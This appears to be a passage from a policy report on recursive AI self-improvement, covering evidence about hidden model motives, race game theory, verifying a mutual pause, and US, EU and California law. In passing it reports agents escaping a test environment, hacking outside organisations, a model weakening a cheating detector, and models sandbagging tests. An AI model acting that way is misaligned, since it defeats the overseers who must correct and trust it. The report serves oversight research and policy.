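Someone who favours going ahead could object that no amount of work will prove an agent has no hidden motive, so a strict burden of proof would in effect be a permanent ban. That objection is fair against anyone who keeps asking for more evidence without saying how much would be enough. The member of the FAR.AI group who could imagine no acceptable conditions did say so openly.

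But the burden of proof doesn't have to require certainty. A drug regulator asks for a trial with an agreed measure of success, not proof that a medicine will never harm anybody. The comparison is imperfect because a self-improving AI, unlike a pill, changes after approval. This difference suggests that approval should cover the process that produces successors, and should lapse if AI changes that process in a way the trial didn't test.

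The evidence required could also depend on how much control a developer hands over. If an agent adjusts the software that schedules experiments, and staff can undo the change within an hour, a good test record may be enough. Letting an agent change how successors learn what people want should require much stronger evidence, and letting it adopt a successor without human approval should require the strongest.

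Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 is a modest precedent. The company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold, but it was not confident enough to rely on that judgement, so it wrote part of the case it would have had to make if the model had crossed. Developers who do this extra work because they can't rule out a crossing are accepting the burden of proof. Their acceptance would mean more if it were required even when the work was expensive, and that depends on the legal force behind the condition.

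### Evidence that could count

Besides clean tests, a developer could offer predictions, which would probably be the most informative evidence. Before anyone tests a new model, researchers would write down what they think motivates it and what it will therefore do in specific situations, then give the predictions to someone who can't alter them.

Whether correct predictions show understanding depends heavily on which situations are chosen. If a model behaves well 95 percent of the time, someone who understands nothing about it but always predicts good behaviour has about a 60 percent chance of getting ten predictions in a row right. In situations where a guess would be right only half the time, that chance falls to about one in a thousand. Ten correct predictions in those situations would be better evidence of the researchers' understanding than 3,000 routine passes.

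Blind audits would test whether investigators can find a motive that somebody has tried to hide. In a stricter version of the exercise described earlier, auditors would receive a mixture of models with and without planted motives, and would not know how many of each. This would reveal false alarms as well as misses, but it would require many models. If auditors found the planted motive in all ten models that had one, they might still be missing up to 26 percent of such motives, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that they find at least 95 percent, they would need 59 successes in a row.

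A developer could also let AI build several successors in turn, with people checking whether each one's motives had changed before it built the next. But after five successions without a change, the chance of a change at each succession could still be as high as 45 percent. An earlier calculation put the acceptable rate at about one in 2,000 for a chain of 20 successions. Establishing that rate by counting alone would take about 6,000 successions without a change, and no company will ever build that many large models just to study them.

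Completing a supervised chain would not be enough evidence on its own. Researchers would also need to explain what keeps a motive stable, predict which changes in training would disturb it, and then make those changes to test their predictions. They could run thousands of successions with small models and use a few large ones to check that the explanation still holds. Engineers trust a bridge they have built only once in the same way, because they understand the steel and the loads and have tested both separately.

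Outside replication guards against a different problem, the company's bias toward the answer it wants. A second team should be able to repeat the work on the same model, using its own tests and with access to the training data. Reading the company's report and finding it reasonable doesn't count as replication.

Finally, people need a way to halt the process that works in practice. OpenAI has some evidence that it can do this. It halted part of its training in July. In September, by its own account, it stopped both training and testing its strongest models after an agent got out of a test environment. Constantin quotes the company as saying that this came "at a real competitive cost". Halting the process doesn't reveal an agent's motives, but it limits the damage if the other evidence turns out to be wrong. This condition applies only to the supervised stages, because the process still depends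 on human approval, and so isn't fully automated, as long as people can stop it and know enough to decide when. The other evidence has to be good enough to justify giving up that power.

The table is a synthesis that no developer or regulator has adopted as a standard. Its judgements about what exists today are estimates based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Evidence | What it would show | How it could mislead | Does it exist today? |
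|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions about motives, made in advance and borne out | Researchers understand the agent well enough to foresee what it will do in unfamiliar situations | The situations were easy, or researchers published only the predictions that came true | Barely. Researchers have explained some failures afterwards, but seldom foreseen them |
| Blind audits passed | Auditors can find a motive that someone has hidden, and don't see one where there is none | Planted motives may be easier to find than those that arise in training | In part. Three of four teams found one planted objective |
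| Motives that survive several supervised successions | The method of building successors keeps motives stable, and researchers know why | The chain is short, or later successors learn to recognise the checks | No. Experiments show traits passing between models, but not a stable motive over a chain of AI-built successors |
| Outside replication | The result doesn't depend on one company's tools or interests | The second team uses the same methods, or sees only what the company selects | In part. METR has examined the pace of research at Anthropic, and outsiders have rebuilt one audit model |
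| A working way to halt | People can stop the process in time, and are willing to | It works in a rehearsal but not under commercial pressure, or work moves to other models | In part. OpenAI has paused some of its own training |

A developer using such a list should also write down, before it starts, which results would count as failure. If auditors miss a planted motive, or a successor acquires a motive that nobody predicted, the developer should have to find out why the method failed and begin the series again. Fixing that one case may be right, but it isn't enough, because the earlier successes came from the same method and no longer count for much.

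## Deciding when other developers may go ahead anyway

A developer could accept strict standards of evidence and still see no point in waiting until it meets them if a rival will start fully automated recursive self-improvement regardless. People would face the danger either way, and the developer that waits would only give up the benefits. Clune's claim that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway is one version of this argument. The argument's strength depends on how large the danger is and how much a second developer would add to it.

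### Two developers with one choice each

Conitzer examines the argument with a simple game. Two developers each choose whether to start RSI. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and its rival nothing. It also causes expected damage r, which both developers suffer in full. Expected damage is the chance of a disaster multiplied by its size, in the same units as the benefit. For example, if there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster whose harm is 50 times the benefit, r is 5.

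Suppose the damage adds up, so that if both developers start, each suffers damage of 2r. The table shows the results for one developer. Its rival's results are the same with the roles swapped.

| Expected damage | Both start | It starts alone | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any r | 1 − 2r | 1 − r | −r | 0 |
| r = 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| r = 3/4 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
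| r = 3/2 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

When r is 1/4, both developers gain by starting, and both end up better off than if neither had. When r is 3/4, each still does better by starting, whatever the other does, but when both start, each gets −0.5 instead of the 0 they would get if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. When r is 3/2, starting hurts the developer that does it, even if its rival has already started.

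Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the whole race between AI companies a prisoner's dilemma. In this version of the game, that description fits only if r is between 1/2 and 1. Starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so if r is above 1, the developer should wait even if it is certain that its rival won't.

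### The flammable house

The result changes if two starts are no more dangerous than one. That would be true if RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. With r at 3/2, a developer that starts gets −0.5 whatever its rival does. If it waits, it gets −1.5 when the rival starts and 0 when the rival waits too. So each developer does best by copying the other, and the game has two stable outcomes, one where both start and a better one where both wait.

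Conitzer compares developers in this position to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would refuse to light a candle if they lived there alone. But if one candle can burn down the whole house and the other neighbour will light candles anyway, refusing doesn't make the house any safer, so both may light them. Conitzer finds this outcome crazy and thinks it is most likely to come about gradually. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles without harm, and when the shops suddenly sell only huge ones, each still expects the other to light them. AI developers may likewise expect everyone to go ahead with RSI because everyone went ahead with less dangerous work.

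What a developer expects of its rival is decisive here. If p is the chance that the rival starts, waiting costs rp on average, and starting is better only if

p > 1 − 1/r.

When r is 3/2, a one-in-three chance that the rival will start is enough. When r is 5, the developer needs to be 80 percent sure, and when r is 50, it needs to be 98 percent sure. The more dangerous RSI is, the stronger the evidence that the rival will start has to be. Developers can also create this evidence for each other by announcing that the race is unstoppable, which makes the others more confident that somebody will start.

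### How much danger a second attempt adds

Conitzer thinks the right model is probably somewhere between these extremes. To extend the game to the cases in between, let s be the damage from a second start as a fraction of the damage from the first.

| A second start adds | Starting is good for both | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two stable outcomes | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
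| As much damage as the first (s = 1) | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| Half as much (s = 1/2) | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| Nothing (s = 0) | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

If the rival is certain to start, a developer that joins in gains 1 and adds damage of s × r, so joining is worthwhile only if s is below 1/r. With r at 5, the second attempt has to add less than a fifth as much damage as the first. So anyone who argues that rivals will go ahead anyway also has to show that another attempt would add very little danger.

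Both numbers depend partly on what people know about motives. Good evidence that a system's motives are acceptable would lower r. The value of s depends on whether two companies' systems would fail for the same reason. If similar training gives both systems the same dangerous motive, the second system adds little risk. If instead each system has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 10 percent to 19 percent, and s is 0.9.

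The little evidence available suggests that s isn't zero. In the reward-seeking experiments, before either model had extra training, an OpenAI model leaned toward its grader much more than the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 did, though the test may have suited OpenAI's models better.

A developer might reply that its own AI would protect people from a rival's, so starting its own self-improvement process as well would reduce the total danger. That could be true only if its AI has good motives. A developer that could show this would already have the evidence that people who favour waiting want.

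### What the game leaves out

In reality, being first might matter more than taking part. Suppose a rival that succeeded alone would impose a further loss on the developer, which the developer could avoid by starting too. With r at 5 and s at 1/2, joining brings a harm of 2.5 and a benefit of 1, so the avoided loss would have to exceed 1.5 to justify it. Axios reports that American companies and policymakers fear a loss of this kind if they slow down alone and China takes the lead. But the winner gets the full benefit only if it can control what it has built, which again depends on the AI's motives.

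A rival's progress may also depend on the leader's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas left to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible because AI companies do copy each other. So a leader that waits also slows its rivals, at least for a while. Slowing down unilaterally can still backfire. In the same example, some safety rules that lower the leader's own risk raise the risk to the world, because they let the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

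Unlike Conitzer's players, who choose only once, developers can also respond to each other over time. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues on automated alignment, denies that the companies are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that Irving thinks the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that each company that stops makes it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz disagreed, but had become much less confident after the summer's security incidents. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in July without waiting for anyone else. Competition therefore doesn't make stopping impossible, although a company would sacrifice far more by stopping with no end date.

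Mistakes about r are more serious than they appear in the game. Suppose starting is a bad idea for everyone, and each of ten developers has an independent 10 percent chance of believing otherwise. The chance that at least one starts is then 65 percent. The game also leaves out the rest of the public, who would suffer the damage without having a choice.

Conitzer admits that a single button to start RSI is a convenient fiction, but points out that people could make the decision clear-cut by defining a clear red line. Such a line would also make it harder for a company to drift into full automation in response to rivals that seem to be drifting too.

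### Anthropic's conditional offer

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if the other leading developers did too and could prove it. It wants several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. A company could pause alone immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who is in the lead. It also thinks that letting the least cautious developers catch up could make everyone less safe.

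This offer makes sense in the flammable house, where each developer prefers to wait if the other does. It makes less sense if r is so high that a developer should wait whatever its rival does. Evidently, Anthropic either doesn't think r is that high or thinks its presence at the frontier makes other developers' work less dangerous.

The word "expect" leaves Anthropic free to change its mind. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had filed paperwork for a stock market listing a week earlier, which led some observers to suspect hype. In February, Anthropic had dropped a promise not to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said then that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused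 Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation.

Outsiders can look at what Anthropic does before other developers act, though they can't determine what its leaders privately want. In September, Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this immediately and unilaterally. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would follow. Anthropic's commitment is better evidence than the June offer because the company has to give something up now. The evaluators could also later help check that a pause was real.

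### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

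On the first day, akrolsmir saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later quoted a total of 1,324. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* estimates that nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's signed on the first day. None of the prominent signatories Mowshowitz lists works for xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

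One signatory at Google DeepMind, who goes by Xerxes, gave a reason directly about motives. Xerxes said people can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

The signatories disagree widely about the danger. Drake Thomas of Anthropic estimates a roughly 40 percent chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks things will probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence, and wants any slowdown to be temporary and to leave progress faster than it is today. Both can support building tools for a slowdown, but they may find it much harder to agree on when to use them, because their estimates of r imply different games.

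Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, called the statement progress but too soft. He wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop before automated research gets out of control, and he expects ordinary security and oversight to be useless once RSI is seriously under way. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August. He demanded that Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pause at once, and he quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop.

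Other critics suspected the signatories of hyping their products or seeking rules that would protect their employers. Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026) that everyone he knows on the list is sincere. That is easy to believe, since the signatories are a thousand employees of different companies, but their sincerity doesn't show that a slowdown would work.

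### Musk's timetable

Musk has given the clearest reason to expect that somebody will go ahead. In an interview, he said that a "hard takeoff" had begun and forecast that xAI would fully automate the improvement of its models by 2027 at the latest. TeamDay's *Elon Musk* quotes the forecast, which includes no safety condition. In August, Musk explained why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of the explanation. The company is now part of SpaceX, and *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reports that Musk said in October it would be renamed SpaceXSI.

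Yet Musk also signed a public call for a pause in 2023, and replied to Amodei's essay in September with "Dario is right". Unlike Altman, he did not promise access for evaluators in his reply.

A competitor can't conclude from this record with 80 or 98 percent certainty that xAI will start. Musk's forecast could be too optimistic, and he might accept limits that bound everyone. But a competitor can't count on his restraint either, so it has good reason to want a way of finding out what xAI is doing.

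### What a mutual pause would have to verify

Developers would first have to agree on what to stop. If they banned only full automation, inspectors would need to establish that people still made real decisions about each successor. They could examine how often reviewers refused a proposal and whether they caught planted faults. If developers banned all AI research that makes models more capable, inspectors would not have to judge whether human approval was a formality, but the ban would stop a larger amount of useful work. Inspectors would also have to tell the banned research from permitted safety research, which uses the same chips, agents and kinds of code. Limits on perplexity apply to the finished model and do not restrict how the company builds it.

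Research is much easier to hide than a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of these methods. Few individuals own that much computing power, but nobody knows how to find every such cluster in the world.

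Two things help inspectors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project will eventually need more chips to test its ideas. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which limits how many people inspectors have to watch.

Automation removes the second advantage. A secret project now needs both rare experts and chips, but it will need only chips once AI can do the research. AI agents are easy to copy and, unlike people, have no colleagues who might notice them disappear into a secret laboratory. However, Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. On balance, a pause will still be easier to verify if inspectors start work before anyone has fully automated AI research.

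Scher lists 28 possible methods of verification. The table groups the most useful by what inspectors would need to find out.

| What inspectors need to find out | Proposed methods | How a cheat could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a secret project exists | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches at short notice | Use a small data centre with very few staff |
| Whether a known company is breaking the rules | Resident auditors, AI that reviews all code, research plans filed in advance | Keep forbidden work off the company's systems |
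| Whether known chips are doing forbidden research | Monitoring what AI models read and write, reviewing training code for new methods | Disguise the work, or move it to chips that inspectors don't know about |
| Whether anyone has made unexplained progress | Independent tests of models | Train the model to do badly on tests, or keep it secret |

Other fields already use some of these methods. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. Methods for checking what a chip is doing still need a lot of development.

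Reviewing training code would be especially valuable. A cheat might discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large data centre to make full use of it. Inspectors are likely to know about the largest data centres, and could forbid training there with undeclared methods. This wouldn't stop a government with a large secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

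Automated code review would spare companies from showing their secrets to human inspectors, but Scher warns that the reviewing AI must not try to sabotage verification. This is a real concern because a model in the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues sometimes weakened a tool for detecting cheating. Developers would therefore need to know something about the motives of the AI that checks whether they are all waiting.

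### How long a pause could hold

Even if everyone complies, a pause becomes harder to police over time. In Gan's example, two countries stop making AI more capable but keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months. If the country that was behind cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped, but if it cheated after two years, it would need less than six.

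The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than either country gains from the pause. In the example this happens after 18.9 months. The pause could last 25.5 months if both countries also did matching amounts of safety research and could verify it, or 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause wouldn't be worthwhile even at the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

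The exact dates depend on Gan's assumptions about costs and benefits, and an agreement that also limited the number of new chips should last longer. Still, a pause of about a year and a half would roughly match the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. It would be too short under the draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which suggests keeping restrictions until alignment researchers have a years-long record of solving problems. If building that record takes longer than the pause can last, developers will face the same choice again with far more computing power and only part of the evidence they were waiting for.

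## Who could forbid it, and how a ban would be enforced

A voluntary pause ends when one developer changes its mind. A law would also bind developers who never promised anything, and it could settle who may lift the restriction. No law in the United States or the European Union specifically forbids fully automated RSI today, so each company's managers can allow it. A legislature could ban it or give a regulator the power to stop it. A court could order a company to stop if the practice violates an existing rule. People in California and Washington are now trying all three approaches.

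### What existing law requires inside a company

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers some of what happens inside AI companies. As enacted in September 2025, its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will get around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its internal assessments every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

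The law lets each developer decide what its framework says. A developer could let AI approve every successor and still comply, as long as its framework allowed this. If the framework required human approval, the developer could rewrite it and publish the new version, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company above the threshold.

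*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the purpose of California's SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for later policies. The law was never meant to settle questions like whether to forbid recursive self-improvement. Under it, companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Ziosi lists recursive self-improvement among the problems California still has to respond to.

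The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, report serious incidents, and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. The European Commission can demand information, require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. But these duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research on models before they reach the market. A developer that keeps a model inside an American laboratory to build other models is probably not covered, even if it sells a related model in Europe.

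The Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, and legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, according to reports collected alongside Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The Act would be even harder to rely on for a successor system that has never been used outside the company that built it.

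The White House has mostly relied on cooperation. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for outside safety checks and for companies to track risks during training. The accord sets no mandatory timetable or sanctions (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Those auditors might notice if a company had removed people from its decisions, but the accord gives nobody the power to make the company put them back.

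### Three bills in Congress

For much of 2026, the main federal dispute was whether Washington should stop the states from regulating AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

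Trahan has since revised that bill, and there are now two stronger ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
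| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Systems never released | Independent reviewers would have access inside the company | The approval requirement concerns release | Government evaluators would test models before internal use |
| Pace of capability growth | No direct limit | No direct limit | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities, or the inputs to development |
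| What a developer must show | Reports and results of independent reviews, with no binding federal safety standard | Enough to get approval before release, using independent verification | That the model meets safety standards set by the government |

The most important difference for full automation is that the SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office that tests AI models, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But CAISI would first have to write such a rule, and a cautious or understaffed office might not write one.

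The SAFE draft also goes furthest on testing models that are never released to the public. In a September letter, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had asked the Senate for independent examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026). If only release required a licence, a company could use an unreleased model to build several successors and apply for approval only for the last one.

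None of the three proposals is law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next one. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the act would have had to become law by September 2026 for those measures to be in force by then.

The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately. The sponsors intend it for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That description fits a model attacking a hospital, but it fits less well when a company has stopped asking people to approve successor models and nothing has yet gone wrong.

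### A direct ban, or a waiting period

The most direct ban is in Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, or that change their own core objectives or shutdown controls on their own, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. Stan (2026) reports in *Civilizational extinction risk* that the agency would license training as well as deployment, place independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory and regulate advanced chips. Employees who disabled safeguards or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system would face criminal penalties.

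This arrangement puts the burden of proof on developers, since the ban stays until somebody lifts it. The agency would still have to decide what evidence about a model's motives was good enough.

California may act sooner than Congress. On November 18, the state published recommendations that include safety testing throughout training and deployment, and authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap RSI. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature starting in January. A cap could limit the speed of RSI, the number of successive models, or how much of the work AI may do, and each kind of limit would need different inspections.

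Amodei prefers a legally required delay, in which developers would wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks. Over the six generations in Häggström's example, Amodei's rule would allow about 12 to 18 months of study in total, compared with 12 weeks under the 14-day wait. But after each wait, a company could still let the model choose its successor without anyone's approval, so Amodei's rule would need a separate requirement that humans make that decision.

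### The lawsuit over autonomous self-improvement

Some opponents argue that the practice is already illegal. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking the San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from building more capable AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

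The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. The plaintiffs name five such practices, including recursive self-improvement. They also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for things that endanger or obstruct a whole community, such as polluting a town's water supply.

The plaintiffs want two court orders. The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. The second would stop them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems. Only the second addresses whether people or AI make the research decisions. If a judge granted only that one, the companies could continue improving their models as long as people directed the work.

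Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) bases much of its case on the defendants' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's statement in a stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. They are weaker evidence of how much of the danger comes from autonomous research, which the plaintiffs would need to show to get the second order.

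No statute makes recursive self-improvement unlawful, so the plaintiffs have to argue that it violates an older rule, and the worst harm they fear hasn't happened. Courts can stop a threatened nuisance before it does damage, but they usually want good evidence that the damage is coming.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property. The Irreplaceable Education Fund argues that it had to move resources from other work to deal with AI risks. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had sued the insurer Aetna, so this part of the case may be easier.

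By November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no ruling had been reported. But a lawsuit can have an effect before a judge rules. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI paused training its most capable models after the filing and said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. The motion is still pending. The pause is voluntary, so OpenAI could end it without a court's approval, which it would need under an injunction.

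Other plaintiffs, AI users in Florida and California, have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. This is an argument for legislation even if developers are willing to stop voluntarily, because a company that slows down to comply with a statute hasn't made an agreement with its competitors.

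### What governments have told each other

Scientists from China and the West proposed an international rule before any of these bills existed. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several red lines for AI systems. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". This also covered building new systems of equal or greater ability. Signatories included the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

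The words "and assistance" made the red line stricter than most current proposals, because it would rule out letting AI do all the work while a person only approved the result. But the signatories signed only on their own behalf, and the statement bound no company or government.

In September 2026, national leaders addressed the subject in a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". In response, the Future of Life Institute's director of policy called for pressure on companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies*). A few days earlier, the institute had welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but said that practical solutions were needed. The criticism is reasonable, because a joint statement doesn't stop a developer until some government turns it into a rule with inspectors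 and penalties.

China and the United States have both endorsed human control of AI in general terms. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called on developers to keep AI always under human control. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That precise commitment could serve as a model for one that people should control any decision to adopt a successor AI system. Compliance would be harder to check, since companies make such decisions in private and may make them often.

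### If a developer removed the last human approval

Suppose a developer in California requires a committee to approve each new model before it takes over research work. The company then lets its current model decide instead. The company uses the next model only internally, nothing breaks, and customers notice no difference.

The table shows who could find out about the change and act on it if each proposal were in force. The times are estimates.

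| Rule or proposal | Who would know | Who could act | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Some employees at once; the state, if the next summary mentions it | The attorney general, if the company broke its own framework or misled the state | Months, probably ending in a fine |
| EU AI Act, in force | The AI Office, if it asked and the company answered | The Commission, if the Act covers the model at all | Months |
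| White House accord, voluntary | Outside auditors hired by the company | Only the company | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent reviewers inside the company | The new regulator, if it judged the model dangerous | Weeks |
| MONITOR Act | Reviewers, perhaps only when the company sought approval for release | The new regulator, by refusing approval | Possibly not until release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company | CAISI, under an oversight rule; the Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Days, if the rule existed or the danger was obvious |
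| Khanna's planned bill | Auditors who report directly to the agency | The agency and prosecutors | Days |
| California's recommendations | Independent reviewers of training and deployment | State officials, using a shutdown order or a cap | Days to weeks |
| The nonprofits' second court order | The plaintiffs, if somebody told them | The judge, by holding the company in contempt | Weeks |

Under existing law, the outcome depends mainly on whether an employee speaks up. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The engineer who changed the setting might not qualify. An employee could also reasonably doubt that the change was dangerous, because the new model had behaved well so far.

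Enforcement depends partly on how quickly officials can respond compared with how quickly the AI can replace itself. If the company's AI can build and adopt a successor every six weeks, two successors could take over before a quarterly summary reaches the state, and three more could follow during an 18-week investigation. If evaluators were on the premises and a rule already covered the case, officials might act before the first successor took over.

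Officials could order the company to return to the last model that people had approved, and forbid it to reuse anything later models had made until people had examined it. This would be better than only putting the committee back, because the committee might then have to judge the sixth successor using tools and tests that the previous five had built. The company could comply only if it had kept the old model and a record of what changed, so a ban should require both from the beginning.

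Fines are a poor way to enforce such a rule because they come after the event, and a company that expected to gain billions from being first might decide to pay. The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which would give them a reason to be careful about ordinary harm. But nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and even after a smaller one, a company can't pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $20 trillion of damage, it could cover at most 5 percent, and its managers would have little financial reason to worry about the rest.

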